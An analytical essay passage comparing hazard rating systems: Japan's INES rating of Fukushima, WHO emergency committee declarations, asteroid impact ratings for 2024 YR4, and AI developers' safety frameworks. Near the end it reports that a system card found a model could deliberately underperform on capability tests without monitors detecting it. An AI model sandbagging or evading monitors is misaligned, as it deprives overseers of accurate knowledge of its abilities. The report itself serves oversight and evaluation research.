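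Shiroya did not set the rating, so this is evidence of the mood among senior officials, not of the director's reasoning. Events at NISA are further evidence of that mood. On the afternoon of 12 March, its spokesman, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that a core meltdown seemed to be under way. NISA had not warned the prime minister's office, and one of Kan's secretaries asked to be told about announcements in advance. NISA's head went further and told staff to get the office's consent before speaking to the press. Nakamura asked to be replaced that day. For a time, his successors either avoided the word "meltdown" or said that the state of the cores was unclear.

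This showed NISA's staff that a frank description of the accident could cause trouble, though none of it was about the INES level. It also meant that they were more cautious about alarming statements than reassuring ones, when simple caution would have applied to both. In mid-March, according to justarepeater's copy of the newspaper report, NISA kept its rating unchanged and said that the crisis would not harm people's health. It said this before anyone had estimated the release, but it wanted two matching estimates before saying that the release was large.

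NISA disclosed on 18 March that the release criterion had not yet been settled, but it never said what estimate would be good enough to settle it or when it expected one. Nishiyama kept saying it was too early to assign level 6 until the day the rating rose to 7.

The best explanation for the delay is a real lack of data until about 23 March, followed by an unusually high standard of proof. Fear of causing alarm probably helped keep that standard high. It is unclear how much NISA's ministry contributed.

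### Why resist a level that triggers nothing?

Level 7 did not require Japan to do anything, and Japan did not base its emergency measures on the INES rating. The government ordered the first evacuations within hours of the accident's start, when the rating was 3. On 11 April, the day before the upgrade to 7, it designated more areas for evacuation because doses there might exceed 20 millisieverts. When the rating was raised, Hirose said the change would not lead to any review of the existing 20-kilometre evacuation zone.

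The pressure to keep the level low therefore came from the comparison with Chernobyl, the risk that more people would flee, and blame for the officials and the company responsible, rather than from any obligation attached to level 7. Evacuation was expensive, but the government was already paying for it at level 5. On the day of the upgrade, Edano apologised to Fukushima's residents, the Japanese people and the international community. In the threshold model described earlier, these consequences count toward K, as lost trade or a delayed product does, even though no rule imposes them.

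The late rating probably did less physical harm than one might expect from a 19-day delay, since the zones did not depend on it. It did more harm to public understanding and trust. Hirotada Hirose, a disaster expert quoted in justarepeater's copy of the newspaper report, argued that when officials put reassurance first, people cannot prepare properly and come to distrust the government.

The delay may even have caused some of the alarm that officials wanted to avoid. By 12 April the plant was releasing less than 1 TBq an hour, far less than in mid-March, but raising the rating by two levels made the accident look as if it was getting worse. Merrifield, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who was then an executive at a nuclear engineering company, made this criticism and thought that a higher rating was due "a week or two sooner", which would mean between 29 March and 5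 April. The NSC's iodine figures would have allowed it somewhat earlier than that. But Merrifield also argued that even in April level 7 might be too high, because the release was so much smaller than Chernobyl's.

By 12 April, TEPCO was publicly more pessimistic than its regulator, even though it had the most to lose. One of its executives said that day that the release could eventually exceed Chernobyl's. Nishiyama could not understand how the company had reached that view and suggested that it did not want to seem optimistic. A company that has been criticized for a month for playing down an accident can find it safer to overstate the danger.

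### Was Fukushima typical?

Japan had raised INES ratings before. In 2004 a burst steam pipe killed five people at the Mihama nuclear plant. NISA first rated the accident 0+, meaning no safety significance, because no radioactivity had escaped and the reactor had shut down automatically. It raised the rating to 1 after investigating the plant's owner and a maintenance contractor, NEI Magazine reported. INES measures radiation and nuclear safety, and its manual excludes ordinary industrial accidents, so an outsider applying the same rules might also have started at 0 despite the five deaths.

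Hungary also raised its rating of a 2003 accident at the Paks plant, from 2 to 3, after an inspection showed how badly the fuel was damaged.

A later leak at Fukushima allows a rough comparison with a different rater. In August 2013 TEPCO reported that 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water had escaped from a storage tank. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced NISA and, unlike NISA, was not part of METI, first treated the leak as a level 1. About a week later, after consulting the IAEA, it raised the rating to 3, according to Reuters' *Japan raises Fukushima radioactive water leak severity rating*. This was much faster than in 2011, and the regulator's greater independence may have helped, but the water missing from a tank is also easier to estimate than the gas and particles released from three wrecked reactors.

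All these revisions went up, but an upgrade alone is poor evidence that the rater was biased towards low ratings. Accidents tend to get worse before they end, and investigators tend to find more damage, so an impartial rater who followed the manual and rated only what had happened so far would also make more upgrades than downgrades. This does not excuse the level 5 rating at Fukushima in late March, when the largest releases were already over.

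Counting upgrades across all nuclear accidents would not settle the matter either. In a statistical study of nuclear accidents, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found INES scores inconsistent and incomplete. Countries also report minor events differently, and serious ones are too rare for meaningful statistics, according to the IAEA manual. To measure how far self-assigned ratings lean low, independent experts would have to re-rate a full set of past events, using only what was known at the time and without seeing the original levels.

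## Does an expert committee make WHO's emergency declarations independent?

At Fukushima, a government agency rated an accident that the same government had to answer for. WHO separates those roles in health emergencies. The state where a disease is spreading reports it, an Emergency Committee of outside scientists gives advice, and the Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). *From PHEIC to PHECs*, an article about Africa's own system for declaring emergencies, presents the committee's advice as a safeguard for scientific independence. But critics have often questioned who sits on the committees and how they apply the criteria.

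An expert committee only partly protects the independence of WHO's emergency declarations. The committee makes it hard for an affected government to block a declaration, but it can do nothing if the Director-General does not ask for its advice. In one Ebola epidemic, the committee itself advised against a declaration for nine months.

### From notification to declaration

The affected state first assesses an event against four criteria: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a substantial risk of international spread, and whether it carries a substantial risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the event meets at least two, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A government can therefore delay notification without missing the deadline by putting off testing patients. Notification can also come late even when nobody is hiding anything.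 PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency* reports that Ebola killed 50 people in the Congo in 2026 before anyone detected the outbreak.

The Director-General then consults the state. An objection alone achieves little, because the question still goes to the committee after 48 hours. The state has more influence through what WHO will need from it later, such as patient samples and permission to send staff. After talks with the health ministers of the Congo and Uganda, WHO thanked both countries in its May 2026 declaration for their "frankness" about the risk to other countries.

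Only the Director-General can call a committee meeting. Under the treaty text published by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, the committee gives its views at the Director-General's request. Members who think an outbreak already qualifies as an emergency have no formal way to say so until the Director-General asks.

The Director-General also chooses the members. Most come from a standing roster of experts that the Director-General appoints, including one person at the request of each member state (WHO, *IHR Expert Roster*). For each event, the Director-General picks people with the relevant expertise, tries to balance the world's regions, and decides how long they serve. At least one member should be an expert nominated by a state where the event is happening, according to a January 2020 analysis by the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University. Jee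 (2020), who served on the COVID-19 committee, recalls in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that it had 15 members. Although a state's nominee would have only one vote of 15 on such a committee, they could answer the other members' doubts about the state's account after its delegation has finished presenting.

Some members also have ties to WHO. Jean-Marie Okwo-Bele, who chaired the first committee on mpox in 2022, used to run the vaccines department at WHO headquarters, according to India Education Diary's *IHR Emergency Committee regarding the multi-country outbreak of monkeypox*. A former employee may judge WHO's evidence well, but may also find it harder than an outsider would to tell the organisation it is wrong.

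The affected state and independent experts present their evidence at the meeting. The state supplies most of the case data, so even a committee that no government controls may be assessing that state's own figures.

The O'Neill Institute argued that the committee's advice gives the Director-General "cover" for decisions that member states dislike, since it is hard to blame an official for following the best experts. It also predicted that a Director-General would hardly dare to break with a committee, because doing so would look political. Two and a half years later, in July 2022, the Director-General did break with the committee by declaring mpox an emergency.

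### What WHO publishes

WHO at first kept the names of the 2009 influenza committee's members secret. It now publishes committee membership, and since COVID-19 its statements have regularly covered members' conflicts of interest. Under the amended treaty, the Director-General must also share the evidence supporting a declaration with all member states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

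The discussion itself remains closed. WHO does not have to reveal what members said, and it has not explained how a committee votes or settles a disagreement. Outsiders must rely on the statement WHO issues after each meeting. The first, in 2009, was 217 words long. The average was about 1,020 words before COVID-19 and has been almost 3,000 since, according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a review of 101 statements issued up to November 2023.

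### Stated reasons and legal criteria

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, checked how closely committees kept to the three legal criteria: an extraordinary event, international spread and a possible need for a coordinated response. They collected all 66 statements on the nine events that committees considered by the end of January 2020. For each statement, they recorded which criteria the committee invoked, explicitly or implicitly, and the wording it used. They left out press conferences because the explanations depended on what journalists asked.

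The committees' stated reasons often did not match the criteria. In February 2016 a committee recommended declaring a PHEIC over Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that doctors suspected of causing neurological disorders, but it mentioned none of the three criteria. Later that year another committee found that yellow fever threatened other countries and called for more international support, but advised against declaring a PHEIC.

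Committees also gave the same criterion different meanings:

- **Extraordinary.** Ignorance about the virus counted towards this criterion for influenza in 2009 and for Zika. MERS, a respiratory disease first reported in 2012, and COVID-19 both came from new viruses that scientists knew little about, but the MERS committee never called its outbreak extraordinary, and the COVID-19 committee did not do so in its January 2020 statements.
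- **International spread.** Some committees accepted a risk of future spread, while others seemed to want cases abroad first. The treaty does not require any. Mullen and colleagues argue that waiting for them defeats its purpose, which is to limit the spread of disease between countries.
- **Coordinated response.** For influenza, polio and the West African Ebola epidemic, it was enough that the event needed international coordination. In 2018 a committee considering a smaller Ebola outbreak in the Congo wanted the whole international community to support the response, but saw no need for a PHEIC because the existing response was "rapid and comprehensive".

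These comparisons use published statements, which may not reflect what committee members thought. A careful discussion can be poorly summarised, especially in a statement of only 217 words. Interpreting such short texts also takes judgement. Mullen and colleagues credited the first influenza statement with meeting all three criteria, but the later review of 101 statements found no explicit mention in it of an "extraordinary" event. One of Mullen's co-authors, the health lawyer Lawrence Gostin, had publicly criticised WHO for not declaring an Ebola emergency in 2019.

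Even so, some of the contradictions are too clear to be misreadings. In June 2019 the committee on that Ebola epidemic called it extraordinary, acknowledged that it had already spread to Uganda, and asked the international community to "step up funding and support". It still concluded that the epidemic did not meet all three criteria.

The later review found the same inconsistency but also some improvement. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to work through all three criteria in its published reasons and explain where its members disagreed.

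### Where the time went in four emergencies

WHO published its official notification of the West African Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014. The committee first met on 6 and 7 August, by which time Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases. It found that the outbreak met every criterion, and WHO declared a PHEIC on 8 August, when there were 1,070 cases by Gostin's figures. Of the 138 days between notification and declaration, 136 passed before the committee met, so the committee's politics or caution cannot explain this delay, for which several global commissions later criticised WHO. The Director-General made the decision to wait, possibly with the backlash over the 2009 influenza declaration in mind.

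**Ebola in the Congo, 2018 to 2019.** This time the committee met early but advised against a PHEIC on 17 October 2018, 12 April 2019 and 14 June 2019. Gostin pointed out in April that the epidemic had reached 1,186 cases, more than the West African one had when WHO declared it an emergency. The comparison is rough, because the West African epidemic had crossed several borders and case totals alone do not show how fast an outbreak is growing. The committee recommended a PHEIC on 17 July 2019, more than 11 months after the outbreak began.

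By then, a single case had appeared in Goma, a transport hub of two million people. The committee also wanted the world to "take notice", which is not one of the legal criteria but is much of the purpose of a declaration. Eccleston-Turner (2020), in *COVID-19 Symposium*, describes a PHEIC as a call for political, financial and technical support. If the committee wanted attention and money, it had as good a reason to ask for them in April as in July.

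The committee met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, and WHO announced that it had too little data from China to decide. The next day the committee split almost evenly and concluded that it was too early for a PHEIC. By then China had quarantined 48 million people. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one. On 30 January, after more cases had appeared in other countries, the committee met again and Tedros declared a PHEIC.

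The harm from waiting depends on how fast a disease spreads. A week is short compared with the nine months in the Congo, but when cases double every few days, they can multiply several times over in a week.

The emergency committee on mpox first met on 23 June 2022 and advised against a PHEIC. Mpox was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak, but few patients became seriously ill or needed hospital care. The committee met again in July and did not reach a consensus, and Tedros declared a PHEIC. The review of 101 statements describes this as the first time that a Director-General overruled a committee. "Overruled" is slightly strong because the committee could not agree, but Tedros certainly went further than its members had advised.

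### The record up to November 2026

Committees have considered twelve events since 2009. Nine became PHEICs and three did not.

| Event | First committee meeting | PHEIC declared |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza A (H1N1) | 25 April 2009 | Same day |
| MERS | 9 July 2013 | Never, after ten meetings |
| Polio | 28–29 April 2014 | After the first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 |
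| Zika | 1 February 2016 | After the first meeting |
| Yellow fever | 2016 | Never, after two meetings |
| Ebola, Congo (Équateur province) | 2018 | Never, after one meeting |
| Ebola, Congo (Kivu and Ituri) | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019, after the fourth meeting |
| COVID-19 | 22–23 January 2020 | 30 January 2020, after the second meeting |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | July 2022, after the second meeting |
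| Mpox (second emergency) | 14 August 2024 | Same day |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026, before the first meeting |

WHO declared three of the nine emergencies after a committee had advised against doing so. With MERS, by contrast, the committee warned in September 2015 that countries remained at significant risk of further outbreaks, but WHO still did not declare an emergency. South Korea had already reported 186 cases that year.

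Tedros has deferred less to the committees over time. He followed their advice to wait in 2019 and January 2020, but he declared a PHEIC without a committee consensus in 2022 and without first asking a committee in 2026. Both times he declared sooner than the committee's usual role would have allowed, so these cases do not support the idea that Directors-General use their freedom to protect governments.

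The second mpox emergency, which lasted until 5 September 2025 according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*, was declared in the usual order, after only one meeting. The 2026 Ebola declaration came even faster, the day after Uganda reported its second confirmed case. Tedros told member states, "I did not do this lightly", according to EMJ's *79th WHA*.

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records the committee's later agreement. This is weaker evidence than advice given beforehand, because members who disagreed would have had to contradict a public declaration during an epidemic. Later events did support the decision. In August the committee described the epidemic's growth in the Congo as "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). By 17 November WHO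 had counted 5,678 deaths among confirmed cases there.

### Deference or caution?

Some critics see the delays as deference to affected states. In *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, Pielke quotes the legal scholar David Fidler, who attributes the controversy over PHEICs to the "radical nature" of the power and its political and economic effects. A single official can declare that one country's outbreak endangers others, while relying on that country for data. Other scholars go further and argue that political considerations, as well as the three criteria, clearly drive the committees' decisions.

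A more charitable view is that committees apply vague terms to limited data. Nobody has defined "extraordinary" with a number, and until the recent treaty amendments a committee could only answer yes or no. The COVID-19 committee complained about this "restrictive and binary" choice. Under those conditions, careful scientists might well ask for another week of evidence.

Mpox in 2022 fits the second explanation better. The disease was spreading in many countries, so there was no single government to protect, and the published disagreement was about how much weight to give mild illness.

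Neither explanation fits the Congo in 2019 very well. The members had plenty of data by June and had already called the epidemic extraordinary. Their chair defended the decision by saying that there was "really nothing to be gained" from a PHEIC and "potentially a lot to lose", because other countries might close their borders and damage the Congo's economy. That is a political judgement, but the chair was trying to protect the Congo from harm by foreign governments.

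The fear was realistic. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) reports that the United States barred travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan within days of the 2026 declaration, although WHO had advised against such restrictions.

In the threshold model, border closures are part of K, the cost of declaring, and anyone weighing everyone's interests would count them. Mullen and colleagues object that the treaty gives committees no authority to count border closures and that their members lack the expertise. They want committees to judge only the three criteria, and WHO to deal with unjustified travel bans separately. The O'Neill Institute uses the same evidence to argue that WHO should add members who understand politics and economics, since committees weigh them anyway.

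The disagreement is about whether a PHEIC describes an outbreak or is a decision about how to respond to it. If it is a description, one was overdue in the Congo by June 2019 at the latest, but if it is a decision, the refusal could have been right if declaring would have closed borders without bringing in much help. The treaty's definition supports Mullen and colleagues, because it covers the event and the response it needs but not the side effects of declaring. The O'Neill Institute's remedy could also make declarations less independent, since the affected government usually has the most to say about the damage to its own economy.

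COVID-19 is the hardest case to classify. Honest experts with too little information could be expected to split almost evenly, as the committee did. But a lack of information had counted in favour of declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009 and Zika in 2016, so it does not by itself explain why the committee waited in 2020. China was also responsible for providing the missing data, so a cautious committee could have served China's interests without intending to.

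The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, said that its members had no competence to consider political aspects, but also that they had thought about how people in China would perceive a declaration. China gained far less time than the Congo, the opposite of what one would expect if deference to powerful governments were the main cause of delay, though the faster spread of COVID-19 makes the two hard to compare. WHO has not published the members' votes or arguments from 23 January, so outsiders cannot tell how many wanted more data and how many were worried about the reaction in China.

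## What happens when several outside teams rate the same asteroid?

WHO's rating of an outbreak depends on one official and largely on one government's figures, whereas asteroids are rated by several teams with access to the same observations. Three centres calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) in California, the European Space Agency's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre (NEOCC) in Italy, and NEODyS, a separate Italian service.

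In January 2025 all three centres put an asteroid called 2024 YR4 at level 3 on the Torino scale, the highest level since Apophis in 2004. Four weeks later it was back at 0. The centres agreed closely for most of that time, partly because they compared results before publishing them.

### From observations to a level

Astronomers use telescopes to measure an asteroid's position against the stars and send the measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 observations of 2024 YR4 from 63 stations in less than six months.

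Each centre then looks for the orbit that best fits the observations. Analysts must judge how much weight to give each measurement and which ones to throw out. Some observatories sent positions for 2024 YR4 without margins of error, and a few used outdated star catalogues. Centres that treat such data differently get different orbits.

Many orbits fit the observations almost as well as the best one. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit the Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, ran a simple version of this calculation for the Moon. They took NASA's published orbit, simulated 10,000 copies of the asteroid on slightly different paths, and found that 410 hit the Moon, a probability of 4.1%.

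The other input is size, which astronomers usually estimate from brightness. A small, shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one, so early estimates for 2024 YR4 ran from 40 to 90 metres. At 90 metres, it would release about 11 times as much energy on impact as at 40 metres, because energy grows with the cube of the diameter.

An asteroid is rated level 3 on the Torino scale if it has at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area, and level 4 if the destruction would be regional. In practice, 2024 YR4 needed a diameter above 50 metres and a collision probability of at least 1% to reach level 3. The best estimate of its diameter was already about 60 metres, so the rating depended on the probability. Later measurements in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) supported that estimate, putting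 the diameter at about 61 metres.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) is the fullest account of the episode. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, interviewed 36 specialists and reviewed about 900 emails. The review was commissioned by the office whose work it assessed, so its favourable verdict deserves some caution, but ESA's statements and the official warnings confirm the main dates and figures.

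A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The three centres soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit on 22 December 2032. Their figures were within 20% of each other, but NEOCC's and NEODyS's were just high enough for level 1, while CNEOS's gave level 0. Two days later, new observations raised CNEOS's rating to level 1 as well.

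| Date | CNEOS | NEOCC | NEODyS | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | 0 at CNEOS, 1 at the others |
| About 21–22 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% | 1 |
| 27 January | Above 1% | Above 1% | Above 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0 |

Having more than one centre was also useful as a backup in January, when wildfires closed the laboratory that houses CNEOS and forced it to shut down its servers. One CNEOS analyst, Davide Farnocchia, kept working from home in Idaho, and the two Italian centres were unaffected.

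By about 21 January 2025, the highest estimate of 2024 YR4's impact probability was twice the lowest. The asteroid centres held technical meetings on 22 and 23 January. According to Farnocchia in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, they compared how they weighted observations, rejected outliers and handled timing errors. They accepted that minor differences would remain, but agreed that the 1% threshold "should be crossed at the same time". The two official Japanese estimates of the Fukushima release, from NISA and the NSC, also differed by nearly a factor of two, but the agencies did not compare them until April 2011.

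All three crossed it on 27 January and made the result official. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, sent its first formal warning outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability of impact at 1.3%.

The estimates peaked on 18 February, when CNEOS reported 3.1% after adding only one new measurement from each of two telescopes. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the probability, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). By 20 February it was well below 1%, and IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February.

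The centres issued their ratings quickly, but the operators of NASA's Goldstone radar in California learned too late that the asteroid mattered. The radar could have measured the asteroid's distance until about 29 December, and one of its specialists told Borzych that such a measurement might have kept the asteroid from ever reaching level 1. Even an immediate alert might not have helped, because CNEOS did not rate the asteroid at level 1 until 29 December, when the operators were away for the holidays.

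### Why the probability rises before it collapses

Suppose an asteroid is going to miss the Earth's centre by 280,000 km, which is close to the real figure for 2024 YR4. Astronomers know only that it will pass somewhere along a line, and each round of observations halves the part of the line where it could be. The Earth covers about 12,800 km of that line (ESA (2025) gives 12,756 km). For simplicity, assume that every point in the possible range is equally likely and that the range is centred on the asteroid's true position.

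| Length of the possible range | Does it include the Earth? | Impact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560,000 km | Yes | 0.5% |
| 1,280,000 km | Yes | 1% |
| 640,000 km | Yes | 2% |
| 320,000 km | No | 0% |

As the range of possible paths shrinks, the Earth fills a growing share of it, until the range no longer includes the Earth. The probability of impact then drops to zero in one step, even though the asteroid was always going to miss.

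An asteroid on course to hit would produce the same first three rows, followed by 4%, 8% and so on up to 100%, so at 2% astronomers cannot tell whether the asteroid will hit or miss. But if an asteroid will miss by 2 million km, even the longest range in the table would already exclude the Earth. Most new asteroids drop off the list early in this way, and the probability tends to rise first for the few that stay on it long enough to make the news.

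Astronomers know this pattern well enough to predict it. In mid-January Farnocchia told NASA that the probability would likely reach 1% by late February or early March. On 22 January Paul Chodas of CNEOS said it could reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

The chance of a Moon impact also rose and then fell, but more slowly. It was 1.7% when NASA gave the all-clear for the Earth, and 4.3% by June 2025, when the asteroid had become too faint to follow. Ground-based telescopes would not see it again until 2028. The James Webb Space Telescope found it on 18 and 26 February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used those images to reduce the uncertainty in its 2032 position from 23,000 km to 720 km, and calculated that it would pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. According to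 EarthSky, NASA announced on 5 March that it had ruled out an impact.

Asteroid raters should expect to downgrade many of their ratings, whereas nuclear raters mostly upgrade theirs. If a centre's probabilities are accurate, 99 of every 100 asteroids that it gives a 1% chance of impact will miss. Asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 hit the Earth about once every 5,000 years, so Farnocchia estimates that one should reach a 1% chance of impact about every 50 years.

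### How independent were the three centres?

The centres all used the same observations, so agreement between them could not show that the observations were right. Comparing their results could reveal only errors in software or judgement. Astronomers checked the measurements by observing the asteroid with several telescopes in the same period, which exposed biases at any one of them. The centres also share a funder to some extent, since NASA pays for CNEOS and supports both the Minor Planet Center and the telescope that discovered 2024 YR4.

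The agreement to cross 1% together is the clearest departure from independence. Without it, the public might have seen NEOCC at level 3 and CNEOS at level 1 on the same day because they weighted a few measurements differently. Comparing results also catches mistakes. But if the experts had disagreed about whether the asteroid had reached level 3, a joint announcement would have hidden the disagreement.

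The centres kept their own methods, and their peak estimates still ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%, which is some evidence that they did not simply adjust their numbers to match in the meetings. The comparison also took less than a week, and the possible impact was almost eight years away.

The agencies coordinated their public statements more tightly than their calculations, so the same reassurance from several agencies did not amount to several separate opinions. Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence officer, asked some outside organisations to match NASA's messages. ESA told its European partners to avoid speculation and to point out that a 1% chance of impact also means a 99% chance of a miss. IAWN let its members promote their own work but asked them not to speak for each other. Borzych judges that this coordination reduced confusion and delayed information by a few days at most,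 but also records complaints that some organisations got too little credit because of the need "to control the narrative".

NASA also held back maps of where the asteroid might fall. IAWN's warning listed the regions in words, including northern South America and Africa. Johnson thought a map would be premature because the errors were large and the probability would probably soon fall. The office also argued that a map of the Earth would leave out the much longer stretch of space where the asteroid could pass safely. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper then redrew it to add several countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map might have prevented this error, though a newspaper could have redrawn that map too.

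NASA staff needed approval from their superiors before releasing information online, and the formal warnings also went through senior managers. ESA published more, and somewhat earlier. This affected explanations more than ratings, since the centres' own websites already showed the probability and the Torino level. CNEOS has since suggested approving basic facts, such as the current probability and size, in advance so that NASA can post them immediately.

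Space agencies can also gain from a frightening asteroid. Borzych's review recommends more staff for NASA's planetary defence office, and ESA used its all-clear to promote its new Flyeye telescopes. But there is little sign that this motive raised the rating of 2024 YR4. NASA made few public statements early on to avoid overdramatising the risk, and both agencies publicised the fall in the probability as readily as the rise. An agency that exaggerated would also have had to explain why the other centres' figures were lower.

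### 1997 XF11 and Apophis

In March 1998, a year before astronomers adopted the Torino scale, Minor Planet Center director Brian Marsden announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028 and that a collision was not out of the question. The news went around the world. Within about a day, analysts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had calculated that the existing observations already ruled out an impact, and astronomers had found images from 1990 that showed the asteroid would miss by nearly a million kilometres.

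No one owned that asteroid either, and other astronomers had the data, so they could correct the false alarm almost at once. It still happened because Marsden announced the result before other teams had checked it. The embarrassment helped persuade astronomers to check alarming results with each other before announcing them, as the three centres did in 2025.

Apophis was a more serious case than 2024 YR4. In December 2004 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%, and it was much larger, at more than 300 metres across. Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* explains that Apophis went to level 4 because an asteroid of that size would cause regional destruction, which ruled out level 3.

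The Apophis alert lasted only days because astronomers found the asteroid in archive images taken three months before its discovery, and the longer record of its path ruled out the 2029 impact. In January 2025, astronomers also found a faint archive image of 2024 YR4 from two days before its discovery, which helped refine the orbit but did not settle whether the asteroid would hit Earth. They found no images from earlier years that they trusted enough to use, so they had to wait for new observations. The 2024 YR4 alert lasted two months, mainly because astronomers had less luck with old images.

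### What explains the speed and the agreement?

Asteroids have no owner, which matters partly because no one can keep the measurements secret, as a nuclear operator or a state with an outbreak sometimes can. Anyone with a good enough telescope can measure an asteroid, and a government that disliked the result could not stop astronomers in other countries from observing it.

Open data is more useful because the calculations take few resources. For 2024 YR4, Japan's space agency ran its own software and got slightly lower probabilities. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) tried a different way of weighting the early observations. While the official chance of a Moon impact was still about 4%, Deen and Lam used their search of old images to predict that the asteroid would pass 22,001 km from the Moon's centre, close to the 22,900 km that de Wit and colleagues calculated from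 the Webb images.

The Torino scale also leaves raters less room for judgement than the other scales do. No one needs to interpret "1%" the way WHO's committees must interpret "extraordinary". A centre that wanted to raise or lower its rating would have to change how it treated the data, and the other two centres could see that its result differed from theirs.

Raters stay careful when their errors soon become obvious, but observations do not always show quickly whether an asteroid will hit. De Wit and colleagues considered a hypothetical version of 2024 YR4 only 10 metres across. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its impact probability was still above 1%, and without Webb nobody could have settled whether it would hit. Its small size would have kept it at Torino level 0, but with a 1% chance of impact it would still have come close to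 IAWN's threshold for a formal warning, which covers objects larger than 10 metres.

These features explain the fast corrections better than they explain the agreement. Nobody owned the asteroid 1997 XF11, and others could check the data, yet the first announcement was wrong. The centres agreed when they announced level 3 in 2025 because they had spent several days comparing their work.

The agreement may also have been easier because level 3 required so little. It led to warnings and more telescope time, and under the space agencies' guidelines it was high enough to begin planning a mission to the asteroid. The agencies' planning group met on 5 February and decided to wait until late April or early May, when the asteroid would be fading from view, unless the threat grew sooner. The wait was reasonable because the group said in advance what it was waiting for, and a three-month delay would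 have done little harm.

The choice could have become much harder if the probability of impact had climbed above 20%, as it did in the worst of Farnocchia's simulations. If the asteroid had then faded from view, governments might have had to decide, before ground-based telescopes could see it again in 2028, whether to start building a spacecraft. Countries under the possible impact path would have had a large stake in the number, and the centres have never had to publish a rating under such pressure.

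## How do AI developers grade their own models?

Unlike the centres that rate asteroids, which have nothing to sell, an AI developer rates a product it hopes to release soon. It uses a scale it wrote itself, and then decides whether the rating should delay the release.

### From threshold to release

The developer first describes the ability that would worry it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the current cybersecurity definition of Critical, the framework's highest level. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a goal.

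The developer then needs tests that would reveal such an ability. It can write them, buy them from specialist firms or use public benchmarks, and it usually combines automatic scoring with sessions in which experts probe the model. Tests quickly become less useful. Questions and answers from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and once every new model gets full marks, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

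Test results also depend on how the developer runs the test. A model that solves a problem on one try in five will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer that allows only one try will therefore measure much less capability than a patient attacker could get from the model. In an October 2024 entry on the page where it logs changes to its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

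A low score can also mean that the model held back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it.

Even a trustworthy score does not determine the level. Someone still has to decide, for example, how many successful attacks show an ability against "many" systems. The company then declares the level and separately judges whether its own safeguards are good enough for release. A model with the highest possible capability rating can still be released if the company is satisfied with those safeguards.

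### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all keep the final decision inside the company.

| | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Anthropic (July 2026 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company rates | Capability, as High or Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Whether models have crossed four thresholds, and how much risk remains after safeguards | Capability, against "critical capability levels" in several areas |
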